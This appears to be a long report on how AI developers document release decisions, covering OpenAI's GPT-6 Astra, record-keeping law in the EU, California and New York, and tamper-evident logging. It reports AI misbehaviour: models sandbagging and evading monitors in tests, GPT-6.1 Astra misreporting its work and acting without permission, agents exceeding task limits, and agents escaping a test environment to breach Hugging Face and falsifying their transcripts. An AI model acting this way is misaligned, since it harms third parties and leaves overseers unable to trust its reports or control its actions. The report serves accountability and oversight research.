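OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, and promised to have government agencies and outside safety organisations test the model. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

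On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It said it would limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, then extend it through Daybreak Blue, an access programme for people who defend computer systems. OpenAI released the model on 3 September with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

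The next table labels each part of this account. *Documented* means OpenAI published details an outsider can examine. *Asserted* means it published a conclusion without the supporting details. *Absent* means its public account of the decision has no such entry, although one may exist in the company's files.

| Link in the chain | What OpenAI published | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Successful attacks on a browser and an operating system, benchmark scores, outside tests | Documented |
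| Threshold | The same two conditions on 7 August and 1 September | Documented |
| Comparison with the threshold | A statement that the company believes Astra meets it | Asserted |
| Safeguards relied on | Refusal training, misuse classifiers, monitoring and restricted access, with test results | Documented |
| Remaining risk | Known weaknesses in monitoring | Documented |
| Why the remaining risk is acceptable | A statement that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Asserted |
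| Dissent | Nothing | Absent |
| Decision-maker | A recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, then a determination by "OpenAI leadership", with no names or date | Asserted |
| Conditions | Limited access to advanced cyber abilities, but no dates or criteria for widening it | Documented |
| Events that reopen the decision | No list for the cyber decision | Absent |

OpenAI does not explain the comparison with the threshold fully enough. Its own experts had Astra attack a browser and the core of an operating system, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It took full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

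These results are alarming, but they cover only two targets, and the first condition refers to many targets. Irregular, a security laboratory that also tested Astra, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the laboratory's seven hardest challenges. OpenAI reports both sets of findings in the card without explaining how it weighed them. The Critical rating brought OpenAI delays and stricter obligations, so it had little reason to exaggerate. If OpenAI had used the same evidence to rate Astra below Critical, outsiders would have had much more reason to ask for the missing explanation.

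OpenAI was more open about the remaining risk. Its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose and hide it, the monitors usually missed it. If the model tried this covertly, according to the system card, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The monitor for customers' tasks runs alongside the work, so harm can occur before it intervenes.

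OpenAI's other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions, and most of the worrying results came from tests in which staff instructed Astra to evade monitoring. Together, these findings make a reasonable argument for release, but readers have to assemble it themselves.

The order of events is also unclear. On 1 September OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient while it was still running a new round of attacks on them. Two days later it reported that it had found more jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and had added protections that it was still testing. Without a date for the approval, outsiders cannot tell whether leadership waited for these results before approving the launch.

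With Daybreak Blue, Astra completed 92 per cent of requests to write a working demonstration of an attack, compared with 2.4 per cent without it. The limits on access therefore matter a great deal, and each expansion of the programme is a release decision that needs its own entry.

The general safeguards will probably change too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI plans to reduce these interruptions. If it does so by making the monitors less sensitive, it will weaken a safeguard that the approval relied on.

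### Who decides at other companies

Developers' policies tend to assign decisions to bodies rather than individuals. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of three companies, describes OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group as reporting to leadership and a board committee. Google DeepMind sent its response plans to internal councils. Anthropic referred high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose directors. Anthropic's policy also called for an "affirmative case", close to a safety case, that identified the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

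Anthropic's current scaling policy requires Risk Reports in addition to system cards such as the one for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. When a company splits its account of a release across two documents, readers have to check that the risk argument covers the same model version and safeguards as the system card, and that both documents existed before the release.

The decision record has to show who made the decision, because a policy states only who should make it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. But it says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so an outsider can't assume that the group considered any particular model.

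### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who gave two reasons. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and didn't always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even where that might be unsafe.

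The quoted passages contain no scores or threshold for release, and they don't identify who made the decision. OpenAI's leaders have given different accounts of it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described it as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. By November OpenAI was citing GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. A product-quality problem, a safety failure and a postponement would each call for a different test before the model could return.

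This matters because OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base. thezvi noted that the first version of OpenAI's framework had one threshold for deployment and another for further training, so a model can fail the first and remain in development. A short public record of the refusal could list the failed tests, the scores, the required level and what must change before the company reconsiders. Readers could then check whether the next model had improved or OpenAI had relaxed the standard.

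### How decision records go wrong

People can change a threshold after seeing the result, and sometimes the rules allow it. According to AiNews, OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework added a clause saying the company "may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to make a rigorous check first, but anyone reading a later approval still needs to know whether and when the company used the clause.

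The scoring rule can also move a result across a threshold. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 per cent, below OpenAI's threshold of 80. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90 per cent. OpenAI had made the same adjustment in earlier system cards, which is good evidence that it didn't choose the rule to suit this result.

OpenAI also retired two of its tests for the most dangerous biological abilities and introduced three new ones. It set preliminary thresholds for the new tests with help from a survey of 14 outside experts. The card doesn't show when OpenAI set those thresholds. But OpenAI published Astra's results on the retired tests one last time. The model was below both the old and new thresholds, so readers can see that changing the tests didn't alter the conclusion.

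Reasons written after a decision are harder to check. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) recounts a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials knew and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It then said it would develop criteria for reporting such cases. The explanation may be true, but only a note from the spring could show that officials had that reason at the time.

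A company can also let an old approval cover a changed product. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's card for "dots", agents that run continuously on the same model. OpenAI tested the dots separately. One test gave them a series of tasks with different limits on what they were allowed to do. When the number of tasks between the first and the last rose from five to ten, the share of samples with moderate oversteps rose from 8.6 to 19.7 per cent. OpenAI would have missed this increase if it had treated Astra's approval as sufficient for everything built on Astra.

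Dissent is the easiest entry to leave out, because minutes look complete without it. The *Wall Street Journal* attributed the end of GPT-6.1 Astra to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. No similar account is public for the model that OpenAI did release, so outsiders may hear about objections mainly when they succeed. To make clear whether anyone objected, a committee can ask each member for a written view before the discussion. If nobody objects, the record should state that too, so that readers don't mistake a missing entry for agreement.

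### Defensive writing and lawsuits

A company's lawyers might advise the committee to write less. Staff who expect a hostile lawyer to read their memos may hedge their opinions heavily or have the real discussion by phone. A frank sentence about remaining risk can also look terrible after an accident, even when the decision was sensible.

The worry is reasonable, but a thin record carries legal risks too. After the hospital attack, the imagined company would still have to deal with its test scores, old emails and staff's memories, but it would have no dated explanation of why it had thought the release reasonable. That explanation would help a careful company and hurt one that knew of a serious danger and released the model anyway, but protecting the second kind of company is a poor reason to keep thin records.

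The form of the record can reduce defensive writing. If every release record has separate entries for remaining risk and dissent, a frank answer looks routine. The committee doesn't need a transcript, only its members' final positions and the reply to each objection. It should write these before the release, when nobody knows whether the decision will need defending.

A company can also keep a fuller version for internal use. OpenAI did this with Astra's Safeguards Report and published a summary without the details that might help attackers. Staff can discuss weaknesses more freely in a document that the public won't see, although a court may order the company to hand it over. Financial auditors face the same risk and still have to document their work.

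## What the law makes developers record, keep and publish

AI developers now also have some legal duties to document their work, though these are much looser than the auditors' duties. The main rules for frontier models are the European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act. The EU rules require developers to keep a detailed file, most of which only regulators can see. The two state laws require large developers to publish their safety policies, which they may redact for certain reasons, but neither requires them to keep much of the evidence behind a release.

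### The European Union

The AI Act regulates AI models separately from the products built on them. A *general-purpose AI model* is one that can do many different tasks, which includes almost every frontier model. Under Article 53, the provider of such a model must write technical documentation covering training, testing and evaluation results, and keep it up to date. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities can ask for this documentation. The provider has to publish only a summary of the content used for training.

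Article 55 adds duties for models with *systemic risk*, which could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Regulators presume that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its provider must evaluate it, document attempts to make it misbehave, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. For these models, the technical documentation must describe the evaluation methods, the measures of success and the results, so it contains much of the same information as an evaluation record. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market.

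Articles 11, 12, 18 and 19 of the EU AI Act apply to high-risk systems, such as products that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Their providers must keep technical documentation for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The duties wouldn't cover every use of a frontier model, since running on a powerful model doesn't by itself make a general-purpose assistant high-risk.

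The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, fills in much of the detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk and requires two main documents. A *Framework* sets out the company's general policy for assessing and reducing risk, and a *Model Report* applies that policy to one model.

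The Model Report is the closest thing in any of these regimes to a decision record. The developer must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, what safety margin it allowed, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate its reasoning. It must also describe how it decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

The report should include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that a reader can check the grading. But if a fifth of the grades were wrong, all five samples would be graded correctly about a third of the time.

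The AI Office receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The developer must keep its supporting documentation for at least ten years after that, and keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, shows how a company might carry out these duties. Its hypothetical developer starts assessing risk when it begins to train the model. It runs lighter tests each time the effective computing power doubles, and before it gives the model new tools or lets new teams use it. It does a full assessment before putting the model on the market, and another at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions.

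METR cautions that the template may not fully comply with the Code. Still, a company that followed it would have a series of dated assessments showing roughly when a dangerous ability first appeared and what the staff did next.

Developers have to publish very little of this. Signatories publish summaries of the Framework and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, and they need only describe the results at a high level. Article 78 also requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. An outsider who asks the AI Office for a full Model Report is therefore unlikely to get it.

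Providers of new general-purpose models have had to meet their duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

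### California

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to *frontier developers*, which train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall on *large* frontier developers, those whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a *frontier AI framework* and comply with it. The framework describes how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and reviews the evidence before it deploys a model. The developer must review the framework every year. Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification.

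Each new or substantially modified frontier model also needs a *transparency report*, which the developer must publish no later than the day it deploys the model. Every frontier developer has to include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
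- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to follow its framework.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, from a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or from the model escaping the control of its developer or user.

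A developer can put the required information in its system card instead of a separate report, so the law doesn't require a document much better than the system cards companies already publish. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". Two companies that run the same hacking test could therefore publish very different amounts of detail, from a page of settings and scores to a single sentence.

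A developer may redact a document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. In the published version, it must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as the reason for the redaction allows. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years, but the law doesn't set a start date for that period.

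For example, the imagined company could write that it had removed two paragraphs on how testers got past the output filter because the details would help attackers. A reader would then know what was missing and could ask whether an independent evaluator had seen it. A note that read only "removed for security reasons" would be much less useful, but the company might argue that it could not safely reveal more.

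A company can avoid the rule on redactions by leaving information out of the summary. It might, for example, report its first-attempt score of 12 per cent and omit the 22 per cent it recorded for five attempts. Since it hadn't redacted anything, it wouldn't have to justify the omission, and the five-year rule wouldn't require it to keep the missing figure.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban might cover a summary seriously distorted by leaving out an evaluation score, but someone would first have to discover the omission. The law does not generally require developers to keep evaluation records, transcripts or minutes.

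California's Office of Emergency Services receives some information that the public doesn't. Large developers send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The incident reports and internal-use assessments are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must produce an annual report of anonymous, aggregated information about incidents.

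SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, according to the full text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). If a federal testing agreement forbade a company to reveal a score, the company might not have to include that score in its California report. Even without such a contract, it could redact a classified score to comply with federal law, but it would have to describe the redaction as far as secrecy rules allowed.

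### New York

New York's RAISE Act began as a much stronger record-keeping law. The early bill, the New York State Senate's *A. 6453*, would have required large developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol, with dated revisions, for as long as the model was deployed plus five years, and to give the state attorney general access to it on request. They would also have had to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the bill also originally included third-party audits and annual reports to the attorney general.

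The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, contains none of these provisions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as more in line with California's law. The definitions, transparency report and redaction rule are nearly identical to those in SB 53. For a model sold for three years, the early bill would have required developers to keep records for eight years. The final Act requires them to keep only the information they redact, for five years.

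The duties begin on 1 January 2027, and some are stricter than California's. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, whereas California requires only a description of its approach. The developer must also get the state's agreement to summarize internal-use risk on a schedule other than quarterly. In California, it can choose another reasonable schedule itself and notify the state in writing.

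Developers also have much less time to report a critical safety incident. They must do so within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't gain time by postponing its formal finding. To prove that it reported on time, it will need a record of what its staff learned and when, which is a good reason to keep an audit trail even though the Act doesn't require one by name.

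Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement names the company, its main owners and its contacts, but includes no model test results. The company must renew it at least every two years. New York publishes a list of the companies that have filed, so the public can see which developers accept that the law covers them.

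Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reported in September that registration would begin in November. The state has since opened its registration portal, and according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the financial regulator has told large developers to register by 1 January. The regulator's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will receive developers' incident reports and quarterly summaries.

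Incident reports are exempt from New York's freedom-of-information law. The exemption for internal-use assessments cites the wrong section of the Act, which is probably a drafting error, since the wording closely follows California's. DIGIT must publish an annual report from 2028, again with anonymous incident data.

DIGIT can still make rules that add reporting or publication duties, which could restore some of the detail that lawmakers removed. Infobae reported that Hochul is also considering whether to require emergency shutdown mechanisms.

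### The three regimes compared

The EU column covers models with systemic risk and includes the Code's requirements for companies that have signed it.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training calculations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations. Most duties apply only with revenue over $500 million | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
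| What they must write | Technical documentation, Framework and Model Report | Framework, transparency report, internal-use risk summaries and incident reports | Same, plus a disclosure statement |
| How long they must keep it | At least ten years after the model goes on the market | Redacted information for five years. No general period | Same as California |
| Who may demand the file | The AI Office | No special right to demand it | No special right to demand it |
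| What they publish | Summary of training content. Summaries of the Framework and Model Report where necessary | Framework and transparency report | Framework and transparency report |
| What they may remove | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets and material affecting cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal compliance | Same as California |
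| Must they explain redactions to the public? | No specific duty | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The state laws don't stop an attorney general from seeking documents through a lawsuit or under other investigative powers. But in both states a developer can legally keep most of its evidence private until somebody has a reason to investigate. Because there is no general duty to retain records, staff may have deleted the most useful evidence by then.

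### Could an outsider reconstruct a release decision?

An outsider could not reconstruct a release decision from what any of these regimes makes public. Suppose the imagined company were large enough for all three to apply. A reader in California or New York could learn from its framework how it sets thresholds, and perhaps that the threshold for the hacking test was 20 per cent. The transparency report would summarise the result and show that no outside evaluator took part.

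The reader might not learn that the result was inconclusive, or that the monitor missed six of 50 staged attacks. The company wouldn't have to publish the four-to-one vote, the objection from the head of security testing, the name of the person who approved the release or the approval date.

The 30-day period for publishing changes to a framework can also leave customers with outdated information. If the company raised its threshold on 1 February and released the model on 20 February, it could wait until early March to publish the change. Until then, customers would be comparing the score with the old threshold. A reader who kept copies of both versions of the framework could later work out what had happened, which makes the published justification for each change one of the more valuable documents the state laws require.

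The hospital attack in August might not produce a public record either. A week of cancelled operations could well fall short of the thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage. Because criminals were directing the model, the attack also might not count as one carried out without meaningful human oversight. The company could then reasonably conclude that it had no critical safety incident to report in either state.

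OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how little California's SB 53 adds to a detailed system card. The law was already in force, and OpenAI published many test results and known weaknesses, but it left out the names of the decision-makers, the date of their decision and any dissent. SB 53 does not require developers to publish any of these.

Outsiders learn even less about models that a company decides not to release. Both states require a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before its release, so this requirement never applied to it. If staff keep using such a model internally, the company must include any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use in its summaries to the state, which are confidential. The EU's Model Report is similarly due when a model goes on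 the market.

The AI Office can check far more than any outside reader can. An official with the imagined company's full Model Report could follow most of the argument for release, compare the result with the threshold and ask for the underlying documents. The official might still not learn of the dissent, because the Code requires the company to explain how it reached its decision but doesn't require minutes of the meeting.

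This arrangement lets developers write frankly about weak safeguards without helping attackers. But the public then depends on the AI Office having enough time and expertise to question the reports, and cannot tell from the published summaries whether the office has read them.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

By the start of December 2026, the European Commission had been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models for only four months. Its first step in a case may well be a request for documents, which the Act doesn't require it to announce. A developer could therefore be answering questions about its Model Report without its customers knowing.

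Only California's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty under SB 53's transparency rules. A lawsuit would be public, but the incident reports that might lead to one are confidential, and the first annual summary of those reports isn't due until 2027. The absence of a lawsuit is therefore weak evidence that a developer has complied.

SB 53's penalties also apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that published no transparency report would break the law without risking a penalty. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum penalty for a single violation is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. The EU could fine the same company about 15 times as much. SB 53 does allow a penalty when a large developer fails to follow its own framework, so a company that publishes a precise threshold and then ignores it takes a greater legal risk than one with a vague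 framework. This gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague frameworks.

The RAISE Act's duties had not begun by December 2026, so New York could not yet have penalised anyone under it. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review. From January 2027, a company that fails to file its disclosure statement can face a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to say how officials would act against companies that don't register.

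## Keeping the record complete and tamper-evident

A company can keep its review record for as long as the law requires and still hand over an altered copy. Suppose an investigator asks the imagined company for its February file after the hospital attack. By then, somebody may have changed the hacking score from 12 per cent to 6, or deleted the transcripts of the six staged attacks that the monitor missed. The testers may also have run an extra test in January, got a worse score and never recorded it, so the file would be incomplete even if nobody had altered it. All of this is easier if the people who approved the release also control the server that holds the log.

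A tamper-evident record lets readers detect later changes, although it doesn't prevent them. The usual methods are good at detecting edits and fairly good at detecting deletions. They can't show that an entry was never made, so a company needs other precautions against omissions.

### Hash chains

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short code, or fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single character gives a very different one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256-bit fingerprints, and there is no publicly known case of two different files with the same fingerprint.

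If a company stored a separate fingerprint beside each record, an editor could change the record and replace its fingerprint too. A *hash chain* makes this harder because each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ || *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the new record, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, || joins the two end to end, and H is the hash function. The first entry uses an agreed starting value in place of a previous fingerprint. Changing an old record therefore changes its fingerprint and every later one.

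A toy version can be checked by hand. Each entry contains one number from the imagined company's file. Each new fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the previous fingerprint by 31, adding the new number and dividing by 997. With a starting value of 1 and a first number of 20, the first fingerprint is 31 × 1 + 20 = 51. The second number is 6, which gives 31 × 51 + 6 = 1,587, so the second fingerprint is the remainder, 590.

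After the hospital attack, somebody changes the number of tasks the model solved from 6 to 3:

| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January: threshold, in per cent | 20 | 51 | 51 |
| 6 February: tasks solved on the first attempt | 6, changed to 3 | 590 | 587 |
| 18 February: staged attacks caught | 44 | 388 | 295 |
| 20 February: committee votes for release | 4 | 68 | 176 |

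If the editor changes only the score, an investigator who repeats the arithmetic will get 587 where the log has 590. If the editor also recalculates all the later fingerprints, the forged log will be consistent. The investigator could then detect the forgery only with a copy of the original final fingerprint, 68, from somewhere the editor couldn't reach. The company should therefore regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider. This also helps date the entries, because a chain by itself shows only their order.

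The toy formula is easy to get around. If the editor also changed 44 to 137, the third fingerprint would return to 388 and the last one to 68. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute record that restores the original fingerprints.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain is awkward for an outsider who wants to check one record in a very long log. To confirm that an early entry leads to the final fingerprint, the outsider needs every later record, and many of those may be confidential.

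A *Merkle tree* solves this by combining fingerprints in pairs. With four records, the company calculates the fingerprints *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It then hashes *a* with *b* and *c* with *d*, and hashes those two results together to get a single fingerprint called the root. To prove that the second record belongs to the log, the company supplies the record itself, along with *a* and the combined fingerprint of *c* and *d*. The outsider calculates *b* from the record, hashes *a* with *b*, hashes the result with the combined fingerprint, and checks that the answer matches the root.

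For a log of four records, this proof needs two extra fingerprints, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for a log of a million records needs about 20. With SHA-256, 20 fingerprints take up 640 bytes. The outsider doesn't have to see any other record.

A dishonest company could still keep two logs and give the root of one to a regulator and the root of the other to an auditor. Each would receive proofs that worked, so they would discover the deception only by comparing roots, which is easiest if the company has to publish them.

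### Commitments

Sometimes a company wants to fix a result now and reveal it later. It can publish a *commitment*:

*c* = H(record || nonce)

The *nonce* is a long random number that the company keeps secret until it is ready to disclose the result. The company then releases the record and the nonce, and anyone can recalculate *c*. If the value matches the published one, the company hasn't changed the record since it published the commitment.

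The nonce is essential when the result is short. If the company published only H("pass"), a competitor could calculate the fingerprints of "pass" and "fail" and see which one matched. Even guessing a score out of 50 would take at most 51 tries. A random nonce of 128 bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so trying them all isn't feasible. The company must store the nonce carefully, because without it nobody can check the commitment.

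The company can also cheat by publishing two commitments, one to "pass" and one to "fail", and later opening only the one that suits it. Each commitment must therefore name its test, and someone outside the company must check that each test has only one commitment.

### False entries and missing tests

These methods show that nobody changed a record after it entered the log, but not that the record was correct to begin with. If a tester types 3 instead of 6, the chain will preserve the wrong number. The company can reduce this risk by having the testing software write each result directly to the log, and by keeping the transcripts so that someone else can grade them again.

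Missing tests are harder to detect, but a company can make them more noticeable by registering each test in advance with an outside custodian. The registration includes the model version, the task set, the planned number of attempts and the scoring rule. The imagined company planned 60 tasks and ran 50. Anyone with the registered plan would notice the difference, look for an explanation and find the note about the ten tasks that wouldn't start. If the company registered a test but filed no result, the custodian could ask why.

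The testing software should also number every run, including those that crash. The imagined hacking test had 250 scored attempts and three crashes, so the file should contain runs 1 to 253. A missing run 87 would be obvious. But if the company had made 260 runs and deleted the last seven, the remaining numbers would still look complete. So the custodian needs to receive each number as the software issues it, or a final count as soon as the test ends.

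Testers could still evade the system by running an unregistered test on another machine. A three-week test uses a lot of computing power, so it may show up in computing bills and the usage logs of the model's servers. An auditor who samples entries from the log would also need to check some of these other records.

The custodian should hold either fingerprints or encrypted copies of the files, depending on the threat. Fingerprints reveal almost nothing and take little space to store, but they can't replace a deleted file. Encrypted copies can, provided that the company doesn't hold the only key. Deposits also need to be frequent, because staff can edit anything they haven't yet deposited without leaving a trace. If the company makes a deposit only on the day of release, its staff will have had weeks to alter the file.

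### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, investigators had to work with incomplete and partly false records. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models when AI agents running on them left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

OpenAI made the link by comparing its records with Hugging Face's. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside storage account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after its own breach, and that its investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. This is strong evidence because the two companies collected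 it separately. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face published its own technical post-mortem, so outsiders don't have to rely entirely on OpenAI's version.

OpenAI's records also show missed opportunities to stop the tests. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, which responders traced to an evaluation of the same kind. The on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and made repairs, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems four days later.

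Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The logs show when the alerts came and what staff did next. OpenAI's report doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought it was safe to continue in June, which a decision record from that day could have shown.

OpenAI also invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to spend six days at its offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of an unauthorised message board containing more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators judged from the agents'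 reasoning that the main motive was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

The investigators also tested whether their records were complete. OpenAI had first given them about 285 transcripts, which staff had selected by searching for signs of the attack. METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR found the transcripts for only three of them. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample, estimated that the first set covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity, and supplied a much larger set.

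With the new set, METR found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and attributed another six to agents in the set. If all 99 attributions are correct, a Wilson interval puts the share of all messages that came from these agents at about 95 per cent or higher. The method worked because the board and the transcripts separately recorded many of the same events. It couldn't identify agents that communicated only off the board, although METR thought this was a small minority of all communication.

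The transcripts still had gaps. Some activity disappeared when an agent's working environment reset, and some transcripts ended too early. METR estimated that it had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they weren't missing any critical steps between 26 June and that date.

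About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they experimented with falsifying them. METR found only small, obvious experiments but couldn't rule out subtler ones. A hash chain wouldn't have exposed the false entries, because they were already false when the system recorded them.

OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. METR, however, found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log, or if OpenAI was describing other attempts, but the two reports don't show whether either explanation is correct.

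OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator control of the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages, but couldn't rule it out. METR could have checked for changes if OpenAI had kept the messages in a hash chain and sent the latest fingerprint every hour to a system that the agents couldn't reach.

OpenAI also limited what the investigators could examine and publish. It restricted the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier episodes in training and a later attack on its own systems. The agreed questions did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its response. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.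 It also admits that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its judgement calls.

The investigators had too little time to read most of the transcripts. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and couldn't be sure that its summaries were honest. METR's account of the agents' motives is therefore less certain than its estimate of how many agents took part, which is fairly well supported because the investigators could check it against the message board.

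A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI's terms and asked for the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents.

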